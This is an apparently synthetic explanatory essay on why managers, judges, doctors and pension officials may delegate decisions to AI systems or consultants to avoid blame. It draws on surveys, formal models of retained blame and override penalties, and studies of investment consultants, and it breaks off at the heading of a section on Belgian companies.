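# Defensibility and blame-shifting as reasons for delegating decisions to AI

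## Why managers choose what is easiest to defend

People who decide on behalf of an organization usually have to answer for the decision to a superior, a court, an auditor or the voters. So they have reason to care about both the quality of a decision and its defensibility, meaning how easily they can justify it to those who can punish them for it. The best option is usually also the easiest to defend. When it isn't, a manager may knowingly choose a worse option because it is easier to defend.

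*C. Y. A* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) reports such a case from a German public administration. A manager had an internal and an external applicant for a post. The external applicant was better qualified, and the manager was fairly confident that he or she would do the better job, but superiors pressed for the internal applicant, who got the post. An AI screening system, which was not part of the reported case, might also have recommended the internal applicant without changing the manager's own opinion. If the manager then hired the external applicant, who disappointed, somebody would ask why the manager had gone against the system, whereas if the internal applicant disappointed, the manager could point to the recommendation.

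People disagree about whether the pressure to choose what is easiest to defend will move decisions to AI systems regardless of whether the systems judge better than people do. Some think it will, because once an organization has approved a system and everyone uses it, following it is safe and an override (a decision against its recommendation) is dangerous. Officials will then follow the system even where they would have done better alone. Others think performance will decide in the end. They expect that an organization that lets a poor system choose its staff will get poor staff, people will notice, and the system will lose its reputation and the protection it gave. A third group expects blame to stay with the human. If superiors and courts will not accept the excuse that the computer recommended it, a manager gains nothing by following the computer and may as well keep the decision. These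 views differ less about psychology than about two factual questions: how much blame a person sheds by following a recommendation, and how soon anyone finds out that the recommendations are bad.

### The basic terms

A defensive decision is one that the decision-maker believes is worse for the organization but safer for themselves. The definition depends on this belief, so a manager who follows an AI system because they think its recommendation is better is not deciding defensively, even if they are wrong. Defensive decisions are not always cautious. Artinger and colleagues mention investors before the 2008 financial crisis who thought an asset was overvalued but bought it because everyone else was buying. This exposed their firms to more risk, but if the purchase went wrong, the investors would not be the only ones who had made the mistake.

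Blame-shifting means arranging a decision so that some of the blame for a failure falls on other people or on a tool. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish anticipatory blame avoidance, which comes before any failure, from the reactive kind, which comes after. An official who blames the software once a scandal has broken is reacting, too late to change the decision. Anticipatory avoidance is the kind that could lead officials to delegate decisions to AI, because adopting software with a possible scandal in mind changes how the decision is made. Cover is the reduction in personal blame that comes from having followed a recommendation. A decision aid is anything outside the decision-maker that supplies a judgment, such as a consultant, a credit score or an AI system.

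How well a decision aid protects a manager from blame depends on how superiors judge the manager. The handbook chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) distinguishes two standards for doing this. Under pure outcome accountability, superiors look only at how the decision turned out, so a recommendation cannot excuse a failed appointment. Under process accountability, they look at how the manager reached the decision, including what evidence and whose advice he or she considered. A recommendation may then excuse a great deal, provided that superiors think consulting the system was the right way to decide.

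*Do the Right Thing*, a study of accountability among managers, found that having to justify themselves can push managers towards the information their audience finds acceptable rather than the most accurate information. In an advertising agency, research staff are likely to favour their supervisors' numerical style, while creative staff are likely to favour empathy and personal judgment. An AI ranking would presumably help a manager defend a decision in the research department, but not much in the creative department.

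### Blame avoidance and passing the buck

The usual explanation of why officials think this way goes back to the political scientist R. Kent Weaver. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), he argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters have a negativity bias and react more strongly to real or potential losses than to gains. Suppose a reform makes half of the electorate better off and the other half worse off by the same amount. The losers will remember it at the next election and the winners may not, so a politician who wants to be re-elected will avoid it, and may avoid even a reform whose gains somewhat exceed its losses. Election results for US state governors fit the theory. Rising unemployment markedly lowers an incumbent's expected share of the vote, while falling unemployment helps weakly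 at best.

Weaver was writing about elected politicians, and most managers don't answer to voters. But public managers do answer to politicians, and Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan found the same asymmetry in how politicians judge them. According to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants*, elected officials who saw performance data became more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when the data showed poor performance. A manager who understands this will work harder to avoid a low score than to earn a high one.

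The strategies that Weaver derived from blame avoidance include scapegoating and "passing the buck", or giving the decision to somebody else. Blame avoidance leads politicians to give up discretion even where keeping it would have let them claim credit. This is the part of the theory most relevant to AI.

*Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (Weaver, 2013) describes how politicians avoid blame for unpopular decisions by handing them over to a commission or a formula. When the United States had to close military bases, Congress left the choice to commissions. In some rounds a commission's list took effect unless Congress voted to reject it, and Congress could accept or reject it only as a whole, so members never had to vote on an individual base. Several European countries went further and adopted formulas for their pension systems. When people live longer or pension finances worsen, benefits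 fall, or payroll taxes or the retirement age rise, without a new vote. The politicians wanted the cuts but not the blame, and the delay between passing the formula and feeling its effects made that possible. A pension formula is very different from a modern AI system, but in both cases officials can let a system make a decision they would rather not answer for.

The same paper reports that commissions have failed far more often than they have succeeded. Congress has mostly refused to give them strong powers on questions such as taxation, where the parties disagree deeply and each fears a recommendation that it dislikes and cannot block. Formulas are also easy to switch off, and Swedish and German politicians softened their automatic pension cuts before elections. If AI follows this pattern, officials will delegate most readily when they want a decision made and do not much mind what it is,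 and they will keep the power to switch the AI off.

Deflecting blame may also fail to protect the person who does it. In survey experiments, Miller and Reeves (2022, *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*) found that elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because they looked like better leaders. This somewhat supports the view that blame stays with the human. The incentive remains, though, because an official who believes that deflection works will still arrange to have something to blame.

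### A survey of 950 public managers

Artinger and colleagues asked managers in a large German public administration about their own decisions to find out how common defensive ones are. The administration has about 20,000 managers across six levels of hierarchy. The head of each section received an invitation and passed it to the managers below, who passed it down in turn. The researchers estimate that it reached between 1,500 and 2,700 people, of whom 950 took part.

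After reading an explanation of defensive decisions, each manager reported how many of their ten most important decisions in the past twelve months "had a defensive component". The average was 2.5. Four in five managers reported at least one, and 17% reported at least five. Defensive decisions were common at every level of the hierarchy. *Play it safe!* (2019), the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the study, adds that preliminary results from private companies show even higher rates.

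Avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates was the reason in 35% of the usable examples that managers gave. One manager expected a senior team member to do serious harm but kept that person in place to avoid a confrontation. Sixteen months later, some of the team's services had stalled and people were leaving. Another 19% of the examples concerned giving in to pressure from superiors, as in the case of the two applicants, and 13% concerned a lack of resources. Few managers saw legal consequences as an important reason. Some examples hardly look like self-protection, such as the office that kept a bad IT contractor because nobody made the effort to find another.

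The claim that managers delegate decisions to AI for cover assumes that they fear having to justify a failure later, but much of what the survey counted is reluctance to have an unpleasant conversation now. An AI recommendation might help with that too, since "the system ranked you second" is easier to say than "I ranked you second", but easing a conversation is different from helping a manager defend a decision that fails. The figure of 2.5 in ten is therefore a better measure of self-protection in general than of the wish for a defensible record.

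Self-reports are useful here because whether a decision was defensive depends on what the manager believed at the time, which outsiders cannot learn from the files. But self-reports cannot show that the rejected option would have turned out better, or what the organization lost by the choice. The reported rate could also be too low or too high. Artinger and colleagues regard it as conservative, because people under-report discreditable behaviour and because superiors who feared the results may not have forwarded the invitation. However, the question began with a statement that such decisions are frequent, which makes them easier to admit to, and a decision with a defensive component need not have been defensive on the whole. The press release goes beyond the managers' answers when it states that some 25% of important decisions were not in the organization's best interest.

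The managers' explanations for defensive decisions deserve less trust than their examples. They mentioned politics in 14% of the causes they proposed but in only 9% of their examples, and those whose work local politicians directly influence did not report more defensive decisions than the others. The researchers suggest that some respondents were using politics as a scapegoat.

### Error culture as a remedy

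A team's approach to failure was the strongest correlate of defensive decisions. Managers reported fewer of them when their team handled failure more constructively (a correlation of −0.31). Artinger and colleagues measured this approach with eight statements, including one that the team's first response to an error is to look for the person responsible. In a negative error culture, people hide mistakes or, if that fails, find someone to blame, while in a positive one they expect some mistakes, because the world is uncertain, and use them to find out what went wrong. Managers who felt able to raise problems with their own superiors also reported fewer defensive decisions, but the correlation was weaker (−0.15). Both correlations are modest, and the full statistical model, which also includes job satisfaction, age and other background variables, accounts for about 13% of the variation between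 managers.

These surveys also don't establish what causes what, because the same people gave both answers in one sitting. Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues (2021), in *Defensive decision making*, did a little better by asking 187 employees in the United Kingdom about their teams and, six weeks later, about their decisions. Employees who had felt safe to take risks and admit mistakes were later less inclined to avoid risky decisions or leave them to others, while those who feared for their jobs were more inclined to. But the scale measures more than defensive decisions, since someone can like to leave risky decisions to others without ever choosing an option they believe is worse. Marx-Fleck and colleagues also concede that the causation may run the other way, with people who decide defensively blaming their organization for it.

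Artinger and colleagues recommend training in how to handle errors, and they want organizations to reward good process over good outcomes because managers cannot control luck. This advice is sensible and inexpensive to follow, but if consulting an approved AI system counts as good process, it may give managers a new way to avoid blame. Experiments on process accountability can test whether people then weigh the system's advice or merely obtain it.

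### What defensive medicine adds

Doctors have faced questions like these for longer than managers have. They practise defensive medicine when the threat of a malpractice suit leads them to depart from sound practice. According to Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits*, David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania physicians in six high-risk specialties in 2003, and 93% said they practised defensive medicine. Mostly they ordered tests, procedures and referrals of little medical value, but many also avoided risky patients and operations.

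Artinger and colleagues compare their 80% with this 93%, but the comparison is loose. Kakemam, Arab-Zozani and colleagues (2022), in *The occurrence, types, reasons, and mitigation strategies of defensive medicine among physicians*, reviewed 27 studies and found rates from 6.7% among Dutch neurosurgeons to 99.8% among Iranian general practitioners. Some of that spread must come from differences in the questions asked as well as differences among the doctors. *Defensive medicine practices and workplace violence among physicians in tertiary healthcare settings* reported a rate of 95% in Egypt, but it counted every physician who had ever done any one of several defensive things, a standard that almost all physicians would probably meet.

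Research on medicine has measured behaviour, which research on managers has not. Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue when military doctors treat them on base, but they can when they are treated off base, and their dependents can sue in either place. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used these differences, along with the closing of some base hospitals, to isolate the effect of the threat of a lawsuit. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that inpatients who could not sue received about 5% less care and 22% less diagnostic testing, with no evidence that they fared worse. So doctors do act on the incentive. But 5% is much less than one might have guessed from a survey in which nearly all doctors admit to practising defensively, because the share of people who ever decide defensively is a poor guide to how much their decisions change.

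### Three uses of a decision aid

A manager may consult an AI system to make a better decision, to justify one already made, or to share the blame. These motives look alike from outside because in each case the file contains a recommendation and a decision that agrees with it. They differ in what the manager would have done without the recommendation.

Someone who wants to decide better will change their decision when an aid gives good advice and ignore the advice when they know something the aid does not. Such a person judges an aid only by its accuracy and delegates more decisions to a more accurate one.

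Artinger and colleagues describe managers who make a decision and then hire a consulting firm to justify it. The firm's advice costs money but doesn't change the decision, and the managers are likely to ignore it if it disagrees with them. Managers who seek advice only to justify a decision they have already made are not delegating that decision.

Sharing blame is different because the advice can change the decision for the worse. The manager prefers the outsider but follows the system's recommendation to choose the insider, because part of the blame for a failure will then fall on the system. The consultants in the example can also serve as scapegoats if the plan fails, so one fee can buy both a justification and someone to share the blame. But only a manager who gives up a preferred option to avoid blame has let a less trusted judgment replace their own. Whether this benefits the manager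 depends on how much worse the advice is than the manager's own judgment and how much of the blame it removes.

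## When a less accurate adviser is the safer one to follow

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much accuracy a manager might give up to avoid blame. Suppose a manager makes the right decision with probability q_H, and an AI system would make it with probability q_A. If the decision fails, the manager suffers a loss of L, in blame or a missed promotion, if they relied on their own judgment, and λL if they followed the AI. Here λ is retained blame, the fraction of the usual blame that stays with someone who followed advice. If λ is 0.5, following the AI halves the blame. If λ is 1, following the AI gives no protection, and if λ is above 1, superiors blame the manager more for having trusted a machine.

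Deciding alone costs the manager (1 − q_H)L on average, and following the AI costs (1 − q_A)λL. Following the AI is therefore safer when

q_A > 1 − (1 − q_H)/λ

With q_H = 0.8 and λ = 0.5, the AI needs to be right only 60% of the time. A manager who delegates to an AI just above that threshold raises the organization's errors from 20 per 100 decisions to almost 40, yet expects slightly less blame than before. If λ falls to 0.4, a coin toss would be accurate enough for a yes-or-no decision. With λ = 1.25, the AI must be right 84% of the time, so the manager will turn down a system that is right 82% of the time even though it would make fewer mistakes. Because L has dropped out of the formula, higher stakes alone don't make delegation more attractive. The important question is whether λ is above or below 1, which experiments on blame have tried to measure.

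The formula compares always following the AI with always deciding alone, but many managers see a recommendation first and then choose. Suppose that exactly one of two options is right and that, after considering the AI's advice, the manager believes with probability p that the AI is wrong. Overriding the AI fails with probability 1 − p, in which case the manager loses L. Following it fails with probability p, in which case the manager loses λL. Following is safer for the manager as long as p is below 1/(1 + λ), which is two thirds when λ = 0.5. So a manager who is 60% sure that the AI is wrong will follow it anyway, which is a defensive decision in the strict sense.

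### Credit for success

So far the manager gains nothing by being right. Now suppose a success brings credit worth G if the manager decided alone and κG if they followed the AI. Deciding alone is then worth q_H·G − (1 − q_H)L, and following the AI is worth q_A·κG − (1 − q_A)λL. With L = 10, G = 2 and both κ and λ at 0.5, the manager prefers to follow the AI only if it is right more than about 77% of the time. That is still below the manager's own 80%, but delegation now adds at most three or four errors per 100 decisions, compared with up to 20 before. With G = 10 the manager never delegates, because deciding alone is worth 6 and following even an AI that is always right is worth only 5.

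If following the AI halves both the credit and the blame a manager receives, it is attractive only to a manager who expects more blame than credit. A manager who is right 80% of the time succeeds four times as often as they fail, so a failure must hurt them more than four times as much as a success helps. For a manager who is right 95% of the time, it must hurt more than 19 times as much. This condition is most likely to hold where decisions often go wrong or where nobody notices success, as when an official screens reports of child abuse and gets no credit for the children who come to no harm. The negativity bias that Weaver found among voters also makes it more likely to hold, but the bias would have to be very strong to make a highly accurate manager delegate to a worse AI.

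The manager would do best to keep the credit and share the blame. With κ = 1 and λ = 0.5, even a manager who gets G = 10 for a success will follow any AI that is right more than about 73% of the time. But this is hard to arrange, because the recommendation protects the manager only if it is on record, and the record also shows that the good idea came from the AI. *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024) argues that career concerns can slow the adoption of AI because openly relying on it may signal low ability. It cites Reif and colleagues' finding that people see workers who use AI as more replaceable, and Almog's finding that people use AI less when their reliance on it is more visible.

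### A penalty for errors made against advice

In the calculation above, managers are blamed less when they follow the AI. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model the opposite case, in which decision-makers face an extra penalty when they override a recommendation and turn out to be wrong. In one of their examples, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial (the risky action) or jail the defendant (the safe one). The outcome is bad if the defendant would commit a crime or fail to appear after release, and good otherwise. An algorithm recommends one of the two actions. The judge and the algorithm may each have information about the defendant that the other lacks.

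Correct decisions cost nothing, whatever the algorithm recommended. Mistakes have these costs:

| Mistake | Loss to the organization | Decision-maker's loss if they followed the advice | Decision-maker's loss if they went against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action, though the outcome would have been good | c_I | c_I | c_I + Δ_I |
| Risky action, and the outcome is bad | c_II | c_II | c_II + Δ_II |

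The organization and the decision-maker disagree only about the two extra costs, Δ_I and Δ_II. A decision-maker who minimizes their own expected loss takes the risky action when they think the probability of a bad outcome is no higher than a threshold, which depends on the recommendation:

- With no recommendation, it is c_I / (c_I + c_II).
- After a "risky" recommendation, it is (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I).
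- After a "safe" recommendation, it is c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II).

Suppose that jailing a harmless defendant causes a loss of 1 and releasing a dangerous one causes a loss of 4. Without a recommendation, the judge releases anyone whose risk is 20% or less. Now let Δ_II be 5, so that releasing a dangerous defendant against a "safe" recommendation to jail causes the judge a loss of 9. The threshold falls to 10%. Suppose the judge hears this recommendation and then believes a defendant's risk is 15%. The expected loss to the public is 0.6 from releasing the defendant and 0.85 from jailing them, so the judge ought to release. But the judge's own expected loss from releasing is 1.35, so the judge jails. The 15% already takes the algorithm's advice into account, so the judge isn't deferring to its superior knowledge.

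McLaughlin and Spiess prove that larger extra penalties for errors make people follow recommendations more often, and either raise the organization's expected loss or leave it unchanged. Decision-makers who are certain of the answer aren't affected, because they don't expect to make an error. The damage occurs in hard cases, and it can be so large that any rule for recommending one action or the other leaves the organization worse off than having no algorithm.

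They also expect the two extra costs to differ. A judge who jails a harmless defendant against advice will probably never learn of the mistake, because nobody sees what the defendant would have done if released. The same is largely true of a manager who rejects a good applicant. If Δ_I is close to zero for this reason, an algorithm will make people more cautious when it recommends caution but won't make them bolder when it recommends risk.

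The extra loss, Δ_II, can arise without any pressure from superiors. McLaughlin and Spiess also derive it from prospect theory, a psychological account in which people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more than equal gains. If the recommended action is the reference point and losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, Δ_II is exactly 5 in the example. Alex Albright's study of bail decisions, which they cite, isolates an effect of recommendations on real judges, but over-adherence alone doesn't show whether a judge fears punishment or regret. The right remedy depends on which it is, because a chief judge who promises not to punish overrides can remove only the fear of punishment.

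Managers have a reason to follow an AI if following it reduces their blame for a bad outcome, or if overriding it increases that blame. The reduction also gives them a reason to seek out an AI, but the increase may give them a reason to avoid one, because they can't be blamed for overriding a recommendation they never received. Dai and Singh (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, find this kind of avoidance in a model of doctors who decide whether to consult an AI before choosing between a standard and a nonstandard treatment. If a doctor consults the AI and the patient is harmed, a court may take its recommendation into account. The doctors in the model consult the AI in easy cases, where insurers pay them for using it and it will rarely contradict them, but may avoid it in harder cases where it would have helped. Greater accuracy can even make them consult it less for some patients,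 because a doctor who plans to ignore the AI runs a greater legal risk by ignoring a more accurate one. Fear of blame therefore may not always favour delegation, and better AI may not always get more use.

### Withholding recommendations in uncertain cases

If decision-makers stand to lose by overriding a "safe" recommendation, an algorithm's designers can reduce the damage by having it make that recommendation less often than its best guess would suggest. McLaughlin and Spiess also propose letting the algorithm return "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain. If it had done so for the defendant in the example, and the judge had still put the risk at 15%, the judge would have applied the ordinary threshold of 20% and released the defendant.

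The proposal works because advice in uncertain cases does little good and a lot of harm. A recommendation that falls barely on one side of the threshold adds little to what the judge knows, yet the judge may be penalized as much for overriding it as for overriding a confident one. These are also the cases in which the judge's private information is most likely to change the right answer. If the algorithm would otherwise say only "safe" or "risky", a "don't know" adds information, because the judge learns that the case is a middling one. Replacing a numerical risk score with silence removes information, which would leave a judge who had no fear of overriding worse off. But for a judge who has that fear, the gain from better use of their own knowledge can outweigh the loss.

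*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested selective advice on 1,083 people, who each decided whether to hire 25 hypothetical applicants. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted, but the algorithm knew only the applicant's personality type. Applicants for engineering roles were always good hires, while some of those for sales and communications were not. Participants made the right choice 69.5% of the time without advice, 76.2% when the algorithm always gave its best guess, and 78.8% when it gave no recommendation for two of the five personality types.

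Silence therefore helped, but an algorithm that was never silent did better still, at 81.6%. Its designers ignored the engineers, about whom participants needed no help, and chose the best recommendation for everyone else. Participants overruled it on engineers often enough for this to work. But they earned a bonus for correct decisions and faced no penalty for going against advice, so the experiment supports selective advice in general but doesn't show how well silence works for people who are afraid to override advice.

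An experiment on fact-checking suggests that hiding an AI's assessment from people when the AI is unsure reduces accuracy very little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to classify statements as true or false with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when they ran the experiment in 2024. The best arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and leave the rest to people. The researchers predicted 75.1% accuracy if people saw the AI's assessment of the remaining cases and 74.8% if they did not, and a second experiment found no significant difference.

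Participants in this study also gave the AI too little weight, whereas the surcharge model predicts too much. When the AI was confident, they would have done better by copying it. But they faced no penalty for overriding it, so the result fits the view that over-adherence comes from penalties and isn't a general human weakness. It may also just reflect overconfidence, which Agarwal and colleagues blame for almost all of the underweighting. They then estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best mixture of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. As a model becomes confident and correct about more cases, withholding its advice in the others matters less.

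Designers must still decide in which cases an adviser should stay silent. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) prove in *Should I stay or should I show?* that, when providing information carries a penalty, the best rule reveals it only where it would reduce the human's expected errors by more than a certain amount. In their two user studies, people could do better when a learned version of this rule chose what to reveal than when they chose for themselves, but the advantage varied with the task.

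Managers who want cover have a further reason to choose badly. The cover from a recommendation is worth (1 − λ)L multiplied by the chance of failure, so it is worth nine times as much when that chance is 45% as when it is 5%. These managers will want a recommendation most in the uncertain cases, which are the ones where the remedy removes it. An organization that adopts the remedy should expect its managers to complain that the system gives no recommendation when they need one, and some may look for another adviser.

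### Why people with more reputation may be more cautious

*Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that senior people, who have a record to fall back on, would be more willing than junior ones to override a bad recommendation. In the paper's model, an expert recommends either a safe option or a risky one. Taking the safe option reveals nothing about the expert's ability, but if the organization takes the risky one, everyone sees whether it succeeds and revises their opinion of the expert.

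Suppose an expert's reputation gains S from a success and loses F from a failure, and b is any bonus for success. The expert recommends the risky option only if they think its chance of success is at least F / (F + S + b). For a junior expert, success and failure might matter equally, so with no bonus the required chance is 50%. A famous expert has less to gain and more to lose. If F is three times S, the required chance rises to 75%, and a bonus worth twice S would bring it back to 50%.

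Experts become more cautious as their reputation grows only if the loss from failure grows fast enough relative to the gain from success. Lukyanov and Vlasova assume this for their main result, and they give a counterexample in which success becomes more valuable at high reputations and well-known experts take more risks. They also suggest that famous experts are cautious because organizations act on their advice more often, which makes their failures more visible. But the probability that the organization acts on the advice cancels out of the formula, so the result depends only on the assumption about gains and losses. That assumption is plausible for someone whose reputation is already near its ceiling.

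*Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025) reaches a related conclusion without comparing juniors and seniors. Safe advice produces no evidence about ability, so advisers who care about their careers hold back some risky recommendations worth making. Neither paper is about managers who override AI, but the argument carries over if superiors blame the AI when its recommendation fails and the manager when an override fails. The managers best able to catch the AI's mistakes might then be the least willing to override it. If superiors hold managers responsible either way, following the AI no longer protects them from blame and the argument fails.

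### Repeated decisions and changed penalties

These calculations all concern a single decision or treat the blame for each decision as fixed. But managers make many decisions, and superiors who keep count can discover that an AI is worse than the people it replaced. The larger the gap, the sooner they can discover it. Suppose superiors know that managers are right 80% of the time, learn the outcome of every decision, and use the rough test that a shortfall is noticeable once it reaches twice its standard error. They will notice an AI that is right 60% of the time after about 16 decisions, and one that is right 77% of the time after about 700. Repetition should therefore end the worst cases of delegating to avoid blame, such as the one that doubles the error rate, but it may leave the mild ones in place for years.

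Both figures are optimistic for many jobs. Superiors rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have done, and it may take years to tell whether a hire was a mistake. The 80% benchmark also disappears once managers stop deciding for themselves, and the comparison gets even harder if every rival organization uses the same AI.

Repetition affects managers too, because a record of successful overrides is worth more to someone with a long career ahead. In a two-period version of their model, Lukyanov and Vlasova find that little-known experts take more risks early on to build a reputation, while established experts remain cautious. Overrides may therefore come mainly from ambitious juniors, if the organization lets them override.

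Superiors can also change the penalties. If they punish failures equally whether or not the manager followed the AI, λ equals 1 in the basic formula and the manager will prefer the more accurate option. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, a bonus for success makes experts more willing to propose risks, while adding committees to approve proposals affects only how often the organization acts on them, not what experts propose.

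Small procedural burdens deserve as much attention as punishments. McLaughlin and Spiess consider a fixed burden on every override, whether or not it turns out well. Having to write a justification might be one. In the bail example, a fixed burden of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 20% to 10%, just as the penalty of 5 for failed overrides did, because the judge bears it every time. If the burden is 1 or more, the judge will jail a defendant they know is harmless.

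Some organizations will want to discourage overrides. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that pressure to follow an algorithm may improve the decisions of people with the wrong priorities, such as a manager who prefers to hire friends. Such pressure can also improve decisions when the AI is more accurate than the manager. No single change of rule suits every case. When Dai and Singh replace the existing standard of care in their model with a rule that makes doctors liable for harm whenever they depart from the AI, doctors stop neglecting the AI for some patients but start neglecting it for others. Superiors may also have their own reasons for leaving λ below 1. They usually chose the AI, and punishing a manager for following it comes close to admitting that it was a bad choice.

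## Consultants as protection against blame

Managers paid for outside advice long before AI could give it, so research on consultants can show whether protection from blame is part of what clients buy. Clients may hire a consultant to gain knowledge, to legitimize a decision they have already made, or to have someone to share the blame for a failure. Clients who buy knowledge should make better decisions, while those who buy legitimacy should make much the same decisions but meet less resistance. Clients who buy protection should follow advice even when they don't expect it to improve anything. The best evidence that some clients do this comes from pension funds.

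### Pension funds and their consultants

Pension fund officials usually leave the choice of shares to outside fund managers, and many pay an investment consultant to suggest which managers to hire. The consultant typically draws up a shortlist, from which the officials choose. In *Picking winners?* (2013), Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez studied these recommendations for funds that try to beat the US stock market, using surveys of consultants from 1999 to 2011. An average of 29 consultants answered each year, and those in the 2011 survey had about 90% of the US consulting market.

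Clients acted on the advice. A fund that gained recommendations from a third of the consultants grew by about 10%, or $0.8 billion, within a year. But the recommended funds' returns were not significantly different from the rest when the researchers gave larger funds more weight, and were about 1% lower when they counted every fund equally. Large funds tend to do worse than small ones, which seems to explain the shortfall, but even after allowing for size, the researchers found no evidence that the advice added value.

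Jenkinson and colleagues suggest that clients might pay for this advice because it gives them confidence, because it protects them from criticism, or because they don't realize how little it is worth. Consultants do not publish their past recommendations, so clients cannot easily check what the advice is worth.

*Virtual Reality?* (Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) makes it more plausible that pension officials honestly believed their consultants' advice was good, because the consultants' marketing material reported strong results. The paper uses records covering 2006 to 2015 that the UK's financial regulator collected from three leading consultants. The consultants claimed that the products they recommended beat their benchmarks by between 1.64% and 2.51% a year. Compared with similar products, the recommended ones earned 0.20% a year less before fees. The consultants had chosen an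 easy comparison, because the average institutional product also beat its benchmark before fees. Even the products that consultants told clients to abandon beat their benchmarks by as much as the recommended ones. Some consultants had also counted simulated past returns, or left out products that had not stayed on their lists for long enough.

### When officials don't act on their own expectations

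Poor performance therefore can't show why clients follow consultants. That requires knowing what the clients expected. *Institutional Investor Expectations, Manager Performance, and Fund Flows* (Jones and Martinez, 2017) uses this information for US pension funds, endowments and foundations that together held about half of all institutional investments in US shares. Officials at these institutions rated the fund managers they had hired, including how well they expected each to perform. Jones and Martinez compared these ratings with the money that later flowed to each manager.

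If officials follow consultants because they think consultants can identify good fund managers, a recommendation should lead officials to invest more only by raising the performance they expect. Officials who expect the same performance from two fund managers should treat the two alike, even if consultants recommend only one. Past performance should also attract money only by raising expectations.

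The data did not fit this account. After allowing for officials' expectations, a fund manager that went from no recommendations to a recommendation from every consultant for every product would gain about 57% in assets, though few will ever experience such an extreme change. Moving from the worst past performance to the best raised assets by about 30% on the same basis. Officials' expectations had little or no separate effect on where the money went, and recommendations had only a mild effect on expectations.

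Jones and Martinez conclude that officials rely on whatever they can most easily defend to superiors, other stakeholders and possibly the courts. They take the idea from Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, who argued in 1992 that a company treasurer's office may hire a fund manager with an excellent record to avoid being second-guessed, and may fire a poor performer as a scapegoat.

The gap between belief and action is better evidence of defensive decision-making than poor returns are, because a defensive decision is by definition one that the decision-maker believes is worse. Poor returns could result from officials mistakenly trusting bad consultants, but officials who follow a consultant without expecting better returns must have some other reason. The method also didn't require anyone to admit to deciding defensively, which was a weakness of the German survey of public managers. But the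 officials may not have harmed the people whose money they invested by neglecting their own expectations, since those did not predict returns either.

The gap could instead arise if the ratings of expected performance were mostly noise, because they would then fail to predict where money went even if officials acted on their beliefs. Jones and Martinez reply that officials agreed with each other about future performance roughly as much as they did about past performance. Delays in moving money could also explain it, but expectations from two years earlier had no major effect on where money went either.

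Other problems are harder to dismiss. Officials rated only fund managers they had already hired, but some of the new money must have come from institutions that had not yet hired those managers and may have believed the consultants. The study also averages the ratings of many officials, so it doesn't show any individual official investing against their own opinion. Shortlists could produce part of the effect too, since officials who choose from a consultant's list will rarely hire anyone who is not on it. Officials may also have had little faith in their own forecasts, with good reason. The study gives strong evidence that expected returns don't explain where the money goes, but weaker evidence that fear of blame does.

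### Politicians on pension boards

If officials hire consultants partly to avoid blame, those who face more public criticism should hire more of them. Andonov, Bonetti and Stefanescu (2023), in *Choosing Pension Fund Investment Consultants*, tested this with data on 173 US public pension funds from 2001 to 2020. Funds with more politicians on their boards hired more consultants. An increase of 22 percentage points in the politicians' share of the board was associated with about 0.26 more consultants, compared with an average of two per fund.

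A lack of financial knowledge does not explain this pattern well. Politicians on these boards tend to know more about finance than the members elected by workers and pensioners, yet boards with more elected members did not hire more consultants. Politicians may have other reasons to hire consultants, such as returning favours, but fear of bad headlines fits the result well.

The same researchers found that funds were more likely to replace their main consultant after poor results. When a fund fell from the 75th to the 25th percentile in a five-year ranking of returns, its chance of hiring a new one in a given year rose by 3.4 percentage points, compared with a usual rate of 5.9%. Among funds in the top half of the ranking, the chance did not vary with performance. Officials may have wanted a scapegoat, or they may have sensibly dismissed consultants who gave bad advice. Performance did not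 improve significantly after the change.

Some consultants provided a useful service without raising returns. After hiring a private equity specialist, a pension fund made about three more investments a year in private funds than the usual eight. Officials who must invest a growing amount of money in private markets may need the extra staff. But the average consultant cost $510,000 a year, about twice the total pay of a pension fund's chief investment officer.

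In a later version of the paper, Andonov, Bonetti and Stefanescu (2025) report that clients of the same consultant adopt similar investment plans and often choose the same private-market fund managers. This similarity may protect officials, because a fund that loses money alongside its peers is harder to single out for criticism.

Begenau, Liang and Siriwardane (2026), in *Explaining the Rise in Alternative Investments in Public Pension Plans*, think beliefs explain more. They studied why US public pension funds moved from stocks into private equity, real estate and hedge funds, which rose from 14% of the funds' risky investments in 2001 to 39% in 2021. Funds whose consultants were more optimistic about these assets invested more in them, and the researchers attribute much of this to the consultants' influence. Funds also tended to follow their neighbours: when nearby funds raised their share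 of these assets by 10 percentage points, a fund's own share was typically 7.2 points higher.

Officials might copy their neighbours to learn from them or to avoid criticism for being different. Begenau and colleagues tested this by looking at funds with less to fear from criticism because they had long-serving chief investment officers, healthier finances or better recent returns. These funds still followed their neighbours, so the researchers conclude that most of the copying is learning. This is reasonable evidence against the blame explanation, though a long-serving officer may also have more reputation to lose, as in Lukyanov and Vlasova's model. The result doesn't directly contradict Jones and Martinez, who studied the choice of fund managers for US shares, while Begenau and colleagues studied how much to invest in shares. Officials could act on their beliefs about private equity and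 still prefer a fund manager whom the consultant has approved.

### Consulting in Belgian companies

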